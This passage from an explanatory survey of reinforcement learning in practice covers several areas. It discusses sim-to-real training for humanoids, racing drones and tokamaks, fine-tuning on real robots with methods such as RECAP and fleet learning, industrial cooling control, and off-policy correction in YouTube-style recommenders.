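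$$\mathbb{E}\,\big[\,\lVert \pi_S(o_{t-k}, \dots, o_t) - \pi_T(o_t, z_t) \rVert^2\,\big]$$

The student can often match the teacher because the recent past contains information about $z_t$. On a slippery floor, the joint speeds and gyroscope readings of the last half second differ from those on a dry one. But if the teacher shortens its stride before it reaches a wet patch, a student without a camera can't tell that the patch is coming, and copying the teacher is then a poor training goal. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a humanoid project that handled this mismatch by combining imitation of the teacher with ordinary reward, so that the student could depart from the teacher where that increased its reward.

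A shorter method gives the privileged information only to the critic. The critic is used only during training, so it never has to work from the robot's sensor data.

### Simulators rebuilt from real scenes

The methods described so far correct or vary a simulator that someone built by hand. Real-to-sim methods build one from recordings of a particular place. Software reconstructs the shapes from photographs, and neural rendering can reproduce how the scene looks from new viewpoints. Physical properties are harder to recover. For example, a photograph of a closed cabinet doesn't show how its door swings, and models that estimate this from images still make substantial errors.

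World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a commercial system. The company records a robot, its surroundings and demonstrations of a task, rebuilds them as a simulation, and varies the clutter, lighting, physics and camera position. To test how well the simulation matches reality, it plays the same sequence of actions in both. In a two-armed box-packing task, the movements of the simulated and real objects closely matched.

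World Labs reports that policies trained this way worked on several kinds of robot with "zero real-world training data". The simulation itself, however, came from real recordings and demonstrations. The company also reports that simulated tests predicted which policies would do better on hardware. It refers to robot learning in general, which can include imitation, so its results are not evidence about reinforcement learning in particular.

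### A humanoid's first steps

Several teams have trained policies for the Unitree G1. Seo and colleagues trained one in 15 minutes using thousands of simulated G1s on a mix of flat and rough ground. The policy outputs a target angle for each joint, and a simple feedback controller converts the difference between the target and actual angles into torque.

Each robot receives a new speed and turning command every 10 seconds. One command in five is zero, so the policy also learns to stand still. The simulator pushes the robot every 5 to 10 seconds, or every 1 to 3 seconds in a harder version, and varies friction, mass, motor response and delay. An attempt ends after 20 seconds, or earlier if anything other than a foot touches the ground.

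Seo and colleagues use fewer than ten reward terms, whereas earlier projects often used more than 20 to prescribe a gait. The main terms reward following the commanded speed and turning rate, and another rewards each step without a fall. A term for foot height guides the leg as it swings forward, and penalties discourage leaning, extreme joint angles, crossed feet and jerky actions. The penalties start small and grow as the robots stay up longer, so the policy can try erratic movements early in training as it learns to walk.

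The discount factor is 0.97, which gives a horizon of about 33 steps, or two-thirds of a second at 50 decisions a second. That seems to be enough for following a speed command, but 0.99 worked better for imitating whole dances.

Moving the policy to hardware is mostly software work. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the procedure for a humanoid. The team exports the actor network and its input scaling as one file, which the robot's own computer runs 50 times a second on readings from the joints and a motion sensor. No sensor measures the body's forward speed, which the simulator had supplied, so the team fills those inputs with zeros and lets the policy infer speed from its recent observations.

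The first run on a real robot often reveals a problem that the simulator missed. When *HuMBLE* (2026) first ran its finished policy on a G1, the robot's ankles were too stiff. The team went back to the simulator and added random bumps to the ground, with a new height every ten centimetres. This probably helped because a stiff ankle causes no problems on a perfectly flat floor. Training still began on flat ground so that the policy could learn a natural style first. A second robot, Atlas R1, had a lot of friction in its ankle linkage, so the team randomized joint friction for it.

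When training takes minutes, a team can repeat this cycle many times a day. Seo and colleagues trained policies to follow recorded human motion, and a real G1 using these policies lifted boxes and completed a dance of more than two minutes.

Companies use much the same method. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a policy trained in a few hours on years' worth of simulated walking. The policy was rewarded partly for resembling recorded human walking, which produced heel strikes and swinging arms. On the robot, a torque controller running about a thousand times a second compensates for errors in how the simulation modeled the motors. Ten Figure 02 robots walked with the same network, which suggests that the policy tolerates small differences between machines. Figure published a video of this but did not report a failure rate.

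### Why walking transfers better than handling

Tang and colleagues found that the more mature uses of reinforcement learning in robotics mostly relied on zero-shot transfer, which worked especially well for walking and navigation. The physics of moving over ground is relatively stable and easy to simulate, and designers can make exploration easier by rewarding every step of progress.

Handling objects is different because so much depends on contact. Materials deform under pressure, friction changes with speed, and a fingertip can stick, slip and let go within one movement. To save time, simulators use simplified shapes that touch at single points, which can produce forces that don't exist and grasps that wouldn't hold on a real robot. Walking also involves contact, but mostly between feet and floor, and a foot that lands a centimetre off target can usually still carry the robot, while an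 error of that size keeps a plug from going into its socket.

Simulation is also harder when a robot must handle many different objects. A walking robot's body stays the same, so engineers can measure it once, but a robot that tidies a kitchen handles bags, cables and bottles of unknown weight, all of which must be simulated. According to Tang and colleagues, simulation has worked for grasping, assembly and turning objects in the hand, where designers can write a detailed reward in advance, but less well for picking up and placing varied objects.

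Fast simulators also leave out some camera effects, such as lens flare and the distortion that appears when a camera records an image line by line. Many walking policies avoid this problem by using only joint and motion sensors. Others use depth images, which differ less between simulation and reality than colour images do. Roboticists disagree about whether better simulators will close these gaps or robots need to practise on real objects.

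### Racing drones

Drone racing provided evidence that zero-shot methods could compete with experts. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a small quadcopter that raced three human champions over three 75-metre laps of a seven-gate track. The humans had a week to practise on the track.

The team trained Swift's policy in simulation, rewarding it for progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in view. They then flew the drone on the real track while external cameras recorded its exact position. The errors in the drone's own position estimates were random, while the errors in the simulated physics were mostly repeatable. The team modelled each type of error accordingly, added both models to the simulator and trained the policy further.

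Swift won 15 of 25 races: five of nine against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. Its best time was half a second faster than any human's. It lost four races by hitting the opponent, four by hitting a gate and only two by being slower. Its policy received no information about the other drone, so it flew just as aggressively when it was ahead as when it was behind.

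Swift and the human pilots each had advantages in the comparison. Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, against about 220 for expert pilots, and had a motion sensor that works like a sense of balance. The pilots' cameras had four times the frame rate of Swift's. The pilots could also keep flying after a crash, which Swift had not been trained to do, and they coped with changes in lighting that could make Swift fail.

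Its successor raced outside the laboratory, in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, where organisers supplied identical drones with one camera each and allowed no external tracking. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, from Delft University of Technology. A network with three layers of 64 neurons sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. It learned in a simplified simulation that varied most physical parameters by 40 to 50%, though the fastest version used narrower ranges for some. The drone reached 28 metres a second, or about 100 kilometres an hour. *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) calls the victory the first AI win over a human pilot in an international racing competition.

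The knockout results give no finishing time for any of the three champions in the races they lost to the drone, and none for the drone in the final. The drone was still much faster, finishing its semi-final in 16.59 seconds, compared with 19.14 seconds for the fastest human time in the published results.

Bahnam and colleagues also compared their simulator's predictions with real flights. Lap times matched closely, but crash rates did not, because the simulator did not model the vision system's errors. Two crashes happened in turns where the acceleration exceeded the motion sensor's limit of 16 times gravity. In another flight, electrical interference corrupted 75% of the camera images, and the drone flew more than 25 metres without a valid image before it hit a gate. The most reliable version of the policy flew more slowly and completed 88% of its 43 flights.

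The Delft drone still could not detect other drones, and in a separate race between four AI drones it ran into a slower competitor.

### Fusion plasma

A tokamak holds its plasma in place with magnetic coils. Specialists normally design several controllers for each plasma shape and redo much of the work for the next one. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced these controllers with a single network on the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. It controlled 19 coils, updating its commands 10,000 times a second.

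The team wrote a reward for the desired plasma shape and current, then trained the policy in a simulator. Because the simulator was slow, they chose an off-policy actor-critic method that makes good use of each sample. The critic was large and had a memory, but the actor had to be small enough to produce an action within a tenth of a millisecond. The team added measured delays, sensor noise and voltage errors to the simulator, and varied the plasma properties that nobody could control in the experiment.

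They also ended the simulated run whenever the plasma entered conditions where they knew the simulator was wrong, so the policy learned to stay where the simulated physics was reliable. The walking robots didn't need this method.

In each experiment, a conventional controller formed the plasma and then handed control to the network. In the basic test, the error over 0.9 seconds averaged 0.62 kiloamperes in the current and 0.75 centimetres in the shape, within the targets of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres. The network also stabilised a more elongated plasma, which was harder to hold because its vertical drift grew at a rate of 1,400 per second, almost tripling every seven control steps. In another test, it held two separate droplets of plasma in the vessel for the full 200 milliseconds. Degrave and colleagues think conventional methods could probably do this too, but with far more engineering.

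Later work covers other machines and other control problems. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, worked on the tearing instability, a disturbance that can end a plasma. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a policy trained in simulation and applied to high-performance plasmas at DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. The policy works from raw magnetic signals, without a separate calculation of the plasma's shape. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) concerns the narrower task of keeping the plasma at the right height.

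*Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (2026), from another group, also targets DIII-D but uses offline reinforcement learning, which learns from fixed data instead of trial and error. gHale (2026), in *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion*, reports that Princeton researchers tested PACMAN, a broader system, in five experiments on a real fusion machine. Human operators set its goals, and the software makes the split-second decisions. PACMAN is a framework for machine learning in general, so those tests don't show how well reinforcement learning did.

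### Balloons, mirrors and traffic

A stratospheric balloon has no engine and steers by rising or sinking into a wind that blows the right way. In *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, Bellemare and colleagues (2020) trained a policy for Loon, Alphabet's internet-by-balloon company, to keep its balloons near a chosen spot. Wind forecasts are often wrong, so they trained the policy on past winds with random errors added. In a 39-day controlled experiment over the Pacific, the policy beat Loon's previous controller. In January 2021, Alphabet announced that it was closing Loon for commercial reasons, which left the policy with no balloons to control.

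Gravitational-wave detectors need extremely still mirrors, but the controllers that steady the mirrors also add vibrations. Buchli and colleagues (2025), in *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, trained a policy with a reward that depends on the frequency of the noise. On the real detector in Livingston, Louisiana, the policy cut control noise between 10 and 30 hertz more than thirtyfold. Like the tokamak, the detector is a single machine, and its engineers had good models of it.

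Traffic is much harder to model because other drivers react. In November 2022 the CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities and public agencies, put 100 automated cars into rush-hour traffic near Nashville. The consortium had trained the cars' policies on replays of recorded highway traffic to leave gaps that absorb stop-and-go waves. Measurements suggested that nearby cars used less fuel, but there was no identical rush hour without the test cars to compare against.

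### Self-driving cars

The CIRCLES policies only set a car's speed in its lane. Tang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that deep reinforcement learning solutions for city driving remained limited to simulation or strictly confined cases.

In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Waymo researchers trained a driving policy on more than 100,000 miles of recorded city driving, combining imitation of human drivers with simple rewards for safety. On the most difficult scenarios, it failed 38% less often than a policy trained by imitation alone. The researchers tested it in simulation, not in Waymo's robotaxi service.

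World Labs states that some of the most successful self-driving cars run models trained on both real and simulated driving. Those models were not necessarily trained with reinforcement learning, because a model can also learn from simulated driving by imitation, without a reward.

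## How do agents learn on the physical machine itself?

A policy trained in a simulator can keep learning on the real robot. To find out when this works, As and colleagues carried out about 100 training runs. Their robot arm had to use a camera to find a cube, then grasp it and lift it to a target position. Their race car had to park at a given spot as quickly as possible, and their four-legged robot had to follow commands for speed and turning.

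All three policies succeeded in simulation and did worse on hardware. The arm reached for the cube but often failed to pick it up, because the simulated gripper made contact differently from the real one and the simulated camera images didn't look like real ones. The car often overshot its parking spot. The team had trained the four-legged robot on a narrow range of commands so that it would have something left to learn.

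### The downward spiral

When the same algorithm, soft actor-critic, ran on the robots with common default settings, training became unstable and the policy did not improve on any of the three machines.

The cause is the critic, whose estimates still fit the simulated physics. If the simulated tyres grip better than the real ones, for example, the critic overestimates the value of late braking, and training makes the car brake later until it skids. The critic's estimates are even worse for these skids because few simulated runs contained them, yet the next policy update relies on those estimates. This is the "downward spiral" that As and colleagues reproduced in simulation by changing the physics only slightly after training a car. The car's performance fell while overestimates spread through the newly collected data.

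New data can correct the critic, provided that it catches up before the policy changes again. Imagine that the policy and the stored data stopped changing. The critic would eventually settle on some set of estimates, and its error $e$ is its distance from them. If each critic update leaves at most a fraction $q$ of the error, with $q$ below 1, then after $M$ updates

$$\lVert e_{\text{remaining}} \rVert \le q^M \lVert e \rVert$$

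For $q = 0.9$, a single update leaves 90% of the error and 20 updates leave 12%. The policy then takes its own step, and the remaining critic error pushes that step off course by at most

$$\beta \, c \, q^M \lVert e \rVert$$

Here $\beta$ is the policy's learning rate and $c$ measures how strongly the policy's update depends on the critic. Engineers can therefore reduce the damage by making more critic updates before each policy update, or by making each policy update smaller. This slows learning, since with $M = 20$ the policy changes once where it would otherwise have changed 20 times. The bound is a local approximation that holds when the critic is already near the estimates it would settle on, and it assumes that critic updates shrink the error.

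### A recipe for continuing on hardware

As and colleagues put together a recipe from standard parts:

1. Train in simulation on many randomized copies of the robot, and raise the number of network updates along with the number of copies. Popular software makes one update each time all the copies take a step, which is far too few when thousands of them step at once.
2. Keep old data. At first, half of each training batch comes from earlier runs. That share falls to zero as new data accumulate, because simulated data reflect the wrong physics.
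3. If the old data are no longer available, run the simulator-trained policy unchanged for the first 5 to 20 attempts, so that the critic has real data before anything else changes.
4. Update the policy once for every 20 critic updates, with a smaller learning rate.
5. Restore the rest of the training state too, including the optimizer's internal averages and the slow-moving copy of the critic that supplies its learning targets.

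The team tested the main components separately, repeating each experiment three times. Reusing data helped on every robot. In a series of four training runs, the later runs learned faster because they could use data from the earlier ones. Removing the unchanged first attempts made little difference to the arm, but the car and the four-legged robot performed clearly worse without them. When the policy wasn't slowed down, training failed on all three robots, even if they began with those unchanged attempts. The hardware comparison changed the update frequency and the learning rate together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

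With the full recipe, the arm went from failing often to grasping almost perfectly in about ten minutes, including the time spent resetting the robot and sending data over the internet. A person had to be there throughout to reset the robot after every attempt and watch for danger. As and colleagues leave fully autonomous practice to future work.

Some tasks need no resets. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, built a four-legged robot weighing 1.2 kilograms that practises by walking back and forth across a circle. Its reward at each step is the distance it has moved in the current target direction:

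$$r_t = (p_t - p_{t-1}) \cdot u_t$$

An overhead camera measures the robot's position $p_t$. When the robot leaves the circle, the direction $u_t$ turns to point back at the centre, so the return trip is also practice. The robot runs on power from a wall socket, so nobody has to change batteries. It learned to walk competently in about an hour without a simulator, using either of two quite different algorithms. As and colleagues warn that learning from scratch on a real system is likely to be highly unsafe and slow. That warning does not apply to this small robot because Lupu and colleagues designed it to withstand hours of clumsy exploration, with 3D-printed parts that are easy to replace.

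### Learning from attempts and corrections

Household and factory tasks take several minutes and involve cloth, liquids and cardboard, whereas grasping a cube takes seconds and involves one object. Most robots that attempt these longer tasks use a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. Companies usually train these models by imitation, in which people operate a robot remotely and the model learns to reproduce what they did. A robot trained this way accumulates small errors over a long task, and it can at best become about as good as its demonstrations.

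The robotics company Physical Intelligence added reinforcement learning to one of these models, $\pi_{0.6}$, and named the result $\pi^*_{0.6}$. The method, RECAP, repeats three steps (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025).

**Collecting trials and corrections.** Two-armed robots attempt the task, and a person labels each attempt a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert operator takes over when the robot is about to make a serious mistake. The reward is the same for every task:

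$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the end of a successful attempt} \\ -C & \text{at the end of a failed attempt} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

$C$ is a large constant. In a successful attempt, the total remaining reward is minus the number of steps left, so finishing faster gives a higher total.

**Training a value function.** A second, smaller network estimates that total from the camera images and the instruction. Its estimate rises towards zero as the robot makes progress and drops when something goes wrong.

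**Conditioning the policy on advantage.** An action's advantage is how much better things went than the value function had estimated. Amin and colleagues calculate it over $N$ steps:

$$A_t = r_t + \dots + r_{t+N-1} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose the value function estimates that a half-folded shirt needs 400 more steps. Fifty steps later, the estimate is 320. The advantage is $-50 - 320 + 400 = 30$, because the robot did 80 steps' worth of work in 50. If a sleeve had slipped and the new estimate were 380, the advantage would be $-30$. The software compares each advantage with a threshold for the task and adds the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the model's input. It marks all human corrections as positive. The model then learns to reproduce every recorded action, good or bad, given its label. When the robot is in use, the label is always positive, so the model produces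 the kind of action that went better than expected in the recordings.

The labels avoid a problem with directly raising the probability of good actions. The usual algorithms for doing that need the probability the policy assigned to each action, which a model like $\pi^*_{0.6}$ doesn't readily provide because it generates movements by refining random noise. The labels also let the model learn from failed attempts, since much of what the robot did in them may have been good.

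RECAP updates the model in batches. The robots collect data with a frozen policy, the team retrains the model, and the robots receive the new version. Each retraining starts from the general pre-trained model instead of the latest version, which Amin and colleagues found helps prevent drift.

### What practice added

The tasks had time limits and strict definitions of success. The robots had to fold a T-shirt or shorts within 200 seconds, fold a button-up shirt within 500 seconds, make a double espresso on a professional machine within 200 seconds without spilling any coffee, and fold, label and stack a packing box within 600 seconds.

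Amin and colleagues compared $\pi^*_{0.6}$ with earlier models trained by imitation and with earlier versions of itself. The most informative comparison is with the version that had learned each task from demonstrations but had not yet practised. Practice more than doubled the number of button-up shirts and espressos completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on both. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except the button-up shirt. The robots already succeeded most of the time on the easier laundry, where practice mainly made them faster. They completed about 50% more items per hour after two rounds of practice.

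Part of the improvement could come from the experts' corrections rather than from reward, but not in the easier laundry task, which used no corrections. Each of its two rounds consisted of 300 attempts on four robots. In another test, the team laid out a T-shirt in a way that often made the robot fold it with the collar facing down, and counted only folds with the collar up as successes. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again with no corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

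Progress was less steady on the boxes. The first round used 600 independent attempts and 360 with an expert on hand, and throughput fell afterward. It doubled only after the second round. In most of the remaining failures, the robot ran out of time.

The team also trained the model on the same data with two established methods, PPO and advantage-weighted regression. Neither improved much on the starting model. The comparison is unfair to PPO, an on-policy method, because part of the data came from older policies.

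In two of the longest runs, robots made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. These runs demonstrate endurance but include no comparison, though earlier robots of this kind rarely had reason to attempt them. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write that reinforcement learning from deployment has recently become practical at scale, and they give RECAP as the leading example. Imitation is still the default way to adapt a vision-language-action model to a new robot.

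### Ninety-six robots and one policy

RECAP needs expert operators to make corrections, and a company can't add operators as easily as it adds robots. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes Collective Experience Learning, a method that uses experts only at the start. Operators first teach a vision-language-action model by demonstration and correction. Then up to 96 two-armed robots practise the same task and pool their recordings, while people only label the outcomes and reset the tables.

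The policy learns to imitate only actions from successful attempts, but failed attempts determine which successes it trains on most often. When a robot fails, the software takes the three seconds of video and joint positions leading up to the failure, leaving out the final third of a second. It searches the whole fleet's stored successes for the ten most similar clips, allowing for differences in speed. It then extends each clip by a second on either side and makes it more likely to be used in training. If robots keep fumbling as they pass a phone charger from one gripper to the other, clips of clean handovers become more common in training.

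Whether this is reinforcement learning is debatable, because the method has no value function and each update is ordinary imitation. But with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, imitating one's own successes and following the reward amount to nearly the same thing. If $J$ is the success rate of a policy with parameters $\theta$, then

$$\nabla_\theta J = J \cdot \mathbb{E}\,[\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau) \mid \tau \text{ succeeded}\,]$$

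where $\tau$ is an attempt and $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ stands for the probability of its actions. The change that raises the success rate fastest is the one that makes the actions in successful attempts more probable. Strictly, this requires that the successes come from the current policy, whereas the fleet's store also contains attempts by older versions.

The tests used two robots that had contributed no training data, with 120 trials for each task:

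| Task | Robots in training | Failures before fleet learning | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 17 | 2 |
| Plugging in a charger and unplugging a phone | 16 | 48 | 3 |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 22 | 8 |
| Packing a phone box | 96 | 25 | 2 |

Altogether, failures fell from 114 to 16 in 600 trials. The new policies also beat six people operating the same robots by remote control, who packed the phone box correctly 75% of the time on average. Their individual success rates ranged from 25% for the weakest operator to 95% for the two best.

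For the phone box, the team tried several fleet sizes. The starting policy succeeded 79.2% of the time. Training raised this to 86.7% with 16 robots, 92.5% with 32, 95.0% with 64 and 98.3% with 96, but lowered it to 70.8% with eight robots and 50.8% with four, possibly because so few robots produced too narrow a range of successes. Every robot practised for the same length of time, so a larger fleet also meant more data, and the experiment can't show whether 16 robots practising six times as long would have done as well as 96.

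Selecting the right successes was essential. When the team used 16 robots and drew successes at random, the policy packed only 64.2% of boxes, well below its starting rate. The improvement in the equation above holds only for one small step on fresh data, but this run took many steps on a mixture of fresh and old data.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* also reports a better result than RECAP on the phone box, 98.3% against 75.0%. Much of the difference may come from the amount of practice, since the RECAP policy had one round of training with 458 new attempts, whereas a single day with 96 robots produced 9,834.

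On that day, an average of 65 robots were moving at any moment outside the lunch break, and the fleet finished 24 attempts a minute, each of which needed a label and a reset. There were 30 faults on 22 robots. Most began with computers or networks, and nine with hardware such as joints and batteries. A new fault occurred every 22 minutes on average, but faults took up only 1.3% of total robot time because the software restarted each affected robot while the others kept working. The team estimates that the fleet would have completed only a third as many attempts if every policy update had waited for one attempt from each robot.

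The model runs on remote servers, so an action can arrive after the program that requested it has crashed. If the robot has since restarted, carrying out that action could be unsafe because the scene may have changed. The software therefore tags every action with the identity of the program that requested it and discards any meant for an earlier program.

### Cooling plants and a distillation column

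Agents can do little trial-and-error learning on an industrial plant, because nobody can reset the plant after a bad attempt and temperatures can take many minutes to respond to a change. Engineers usually train the agent first on the plant's logs or in a simulator, and restrict what it may do once it controls the plant.

Commercial cooling was an early success. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) describes live experiments that DeepMind and Google ran at two facilities with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building controls. The controller learned from data recorded at the facilities and had to keep the equipment and temperatures within limits. It used about 9% less energy than the existing controls at one site and 13% less at the other. Savings of this size are hard to measure because cooling demand depends on the weather and how many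 people are in the building. The paper lists evaluation as one of the main difficulties, along with learning from old data and satisfying the constraints.

The project grew out of work on Google's own data centres. In 2018 Google let software directly control the cooling in several of them and reported average energy savings of about 30%. Google said that neural networks predicted how much energy different settings would use, and the software picked the best settings that met its safety limits. That is closer to prediction followed by optimization than to learning from reward, so the 30% figure isn't evidence for reinforcement learning.

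In early 2022 Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, let a reinforcement learning controller run a distillation column for 35 days at a chemical plant that now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa had first trained the controller in a simulator of the plant. The controller had to keep the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible, and changes in the weather kept disturbing both. Conventional automatic control had not managed this, so operators had been adjusting the valves by hand. ENEOS Materials adopted the controller permanently in 2023, and Yokogawa reported that it used 40% less steam than manual operation. The saving is large partly because it was measured against manual operation, and a plant that already has a well-tuned automatic controller would have less to gain.

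### Will robots learn mainly in simulation?

Nobody in this field proposes giving up real data entirely, but researchers disagree about where robots will do most of their trial and error.

Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (2026) predicts that robots will do reinforcement learning in traditional simulators (programs with explicit physics) rebuilt from recordings of real scenes. Vedder expects robotics to follow language models, which first learned by imitating text and now spend most of their training compute on reinforcement learning in artificial environments. Robot models are still at the imitation stage and are unreliable, and in Vedder's view it is untenable for people to correct them by hand on every new task. The fleet experiment supports this view, because even without expert corrections, someone had to reset a table and label an attempt every two or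 three seconds, which a simulator can do without human labour.

One weakness of the analogy with language models is that a simulator only approximates physical objects such as shirts. A model learning to program can train with the same compilers and tests that professional programmers use, so its training closely matches the job. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, notes that training in simulation worked for Figure's walking robots but works less well for many other tasks. Lee uses the same gap between simulation and reality, called the sim-to-real gap, to explain why language models have advanced faster in programming and mathematics than in law or sales. If that is right, the history of language models gives reason to expect success for robots mainly on tasks that a simulator can reproduce closely.

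Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argued for learning from real experience in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that experience a system generates for itself lets it rehearse but contains no new information about the world, so the knowledge has to come from somewhere else. Patel objected that airline pilots learn a great deal in simulators. Levine replied that pilots use the simulator knowing they will have to fly a real aircraft, whereas a model trained on simulated data just learns to master the simulation.

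Levine's point about information is correct but doesn't settle the question. A chess program that knows only the rules can become very strong by playing itself, because practice turns knowledge into skill. A robot could gain skill the same way in a simulator built from accurate measurements. But practice in a simulator can't reveal that a measurement was wrong. Levine also sees a use for simulation, and concludes in the interview that a model well grounded in real data will be able to make better use of simulated data, much as language models now learn from synthetic text.

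Both sides have commercial interests. Physical Intelligence collects real robot data on a large scale. World Labs, which argues that testing on hardware is slow and costly, bought a company in July 2026 that turns real tasks into simulations.

The grasping experiment suggests that the answer may depend on the task and that simulated and real practice can work together. In that experiment, As and colleagues did most of the training in simulation and needed only ten minutes of real practice to correct for the contact between gripper and cube, which the simulator had modeled wrongly. For laundry and coffee, where most of the task involves contact with cloth and liquids, Physical Intelligence got its results from real attempts. If a simulation produced the same improvement on button-up shirts, that would be strong evidence for Vedder's view.

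Lupu and colleagues point out that a robot in use will meet conditions that its designers didn't know about or modelled badly, and they cite overheating as an effect that is hard to simulate. Engineers can deal with slow changes by measuring the machine again, updating the simulator and sending out a new policy. That process is too slow if a motor loses power halfway through a shift, so the robot must either rely on the range of conditions its training covered or learn while it works.

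## What does reinforcement learning do on online platforms?

The fleet of 96 robots finished 24 attempts a minute, and people had to label and reset every one. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that LinkedIn's notification system handles an average of 100,000 requests a second. Its users supply the outcomes by opening the app or ignoring it. Platforms therefore have plenty of real data, but most of it comes from older policies, and many improvements are so small that engineers can detect them only by testing on a very large number of people.

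### The platform as an environment

Before they can use reinforcement learning, engineers have to decide what counts as a state, an action and a reward. Typical choices look like this:

| Service | State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video feed | What the user has watched and clicked | Which videos to show | Clicks, watch time |
| Notifications | Recent notifications and visits | Send now or not | Clicks and return visits, less a penalty for sending too many |
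| Ad bidding | Budget, days left, yesterday's results | Settings of the bidding software | Budget spent, cost per click |
| Ride dispatch | A driver's place and time | Which request to serve | The fare |

In the first two rows, the user is part of the environment. Each recommendation changes the history that the next one is based on, and it may also change the user's tastes.

### One decision or a whole session

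A contextual bandit treats each decision separately. It observes a context, picks an action and collects a reward, assuming that its choice does not affect the next context. This is reinforcement learning with a discount factor of zero. Other methods optimize a whole sequence of decisions.

Suppose a sensational clip has a 30% chance of a click but leads to only one further click on average, because many viewers then leave. A documentary has a 25% chance of a click and leads to two further clicks on average. A bandit picks the clip because it considers only the immediate click. A sequence method also counts later clicks. If each of those counts for 0.9, the clip scores $0.30 + 0.9 = 1.20$ and the documentary scores $0.25 + 1.8 = 2.05$, so the sequence method picks the documentary.

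A company's use of reinforcement learning doesn't show that its system pursues long-term reward. OneRec, a recommender from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, uses reinforcement learning in production. But *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) points out that OneRec is trained to agree with a model that scores items, rather than to pursue long-term reward.

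*RecoMind* (2025) compared the two approaches on a video platform, in a test with 40 million users. Users watched 8.85% more videos under the policy trained on whole sessions than under a policy that optimized one step ahead. "Long" watches rose by 15.81%, though a watch counted as long after only ten seconds. Users also saved more videos. Because the policy's objective ended with the session, the result is weak evidence about whether people were glad of the extra viewing a week later.

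### What old logs leave out

YouTube's recommender of the late 2010s is still the clearest case to learn from, because *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) reports both the method and its live tests. The policy chose candidates from millions of videos, and a separate model ranked these together with candidates from other sources. The reward reflected clicks and watch time, summed over the next 4 to 10 hours.

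The team had no realistic simulator of YouTube's users, and it couldn't show people videos at random because some would have been inappropriate. It therefore had to train the recommender on logs, which contain reactions only to the videos that earlier recommenders showed.

The training algorithm, REINFORCE, raises the probability of each logged action in proportion to the reward that followed. On logs from another policy, this goes wrong. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten items whose rewards are 1 to 10 and an old policy that prefers the bad ones, showing the worst item ten times as often as the best. Uncorrected training leads to

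$$\pi(a) = \frac{r(a)\,\beta(a)}{\sum_{a'} r(a')\,\beta(a')}$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the old policy. The best item has ten times the reward but a tenth of the exposure, so the new policy shows the best and the worst equally often, each about 4.5% of the time.

The remedy is to multiply each logged example by an importance weight, the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's:

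$$\omega(s,a) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)}$$

If the old policy showed an item with probability 0.02 and the new one shows it with probability 0.10, the weight is 5, and one click counts as five. In 1,000 page views, the old policy would have shown the item about 20 times. If it got two clicks, the expected number under the new policy, which would show it about 100 times, is ten, the same as two clicks multiplied by the weight of 5. An item that the new policy shows less often than the old one gets a weight below 1.

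YouTube had not recorded the old probabilities, and several recommenders had contributed to the logs. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a second output of their network to predict what this mixture of older policies would choose, and used its predictions as $\beta$.

The exact weight for a whole session also includes the ratio for every later action. Four ratios of 5 multiply to 625, so a few sessions could dominate training. Chen and colleagues kept only the first ratio, which makes the estimate steadier but slightly biased. Matveev and colleagues, working on music recommendation at the Russian company VK, restored several of the later ratios. This raised the estimated reward, but the team estimated it from logged data and ran no live test.

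A single ratio can be extreme too. If an item's probability rises from 0.0001 under the old policy to 0.05 under the new one, one accidental click counts as 500. Chen and colleagues capped the weight at $e^3$, or about 20. The cap gives too little credit to a good video that the old policy almost never showed, but when they raised it to $e^5$, about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%.

Their other change dealt with the fact that YouTube shows a page of videos, whereas the standard method learns to find the single best one. They multiplied each update by

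$$\lambda_K = K\,(1 - \pi(a \mid s))^{K-1}$$

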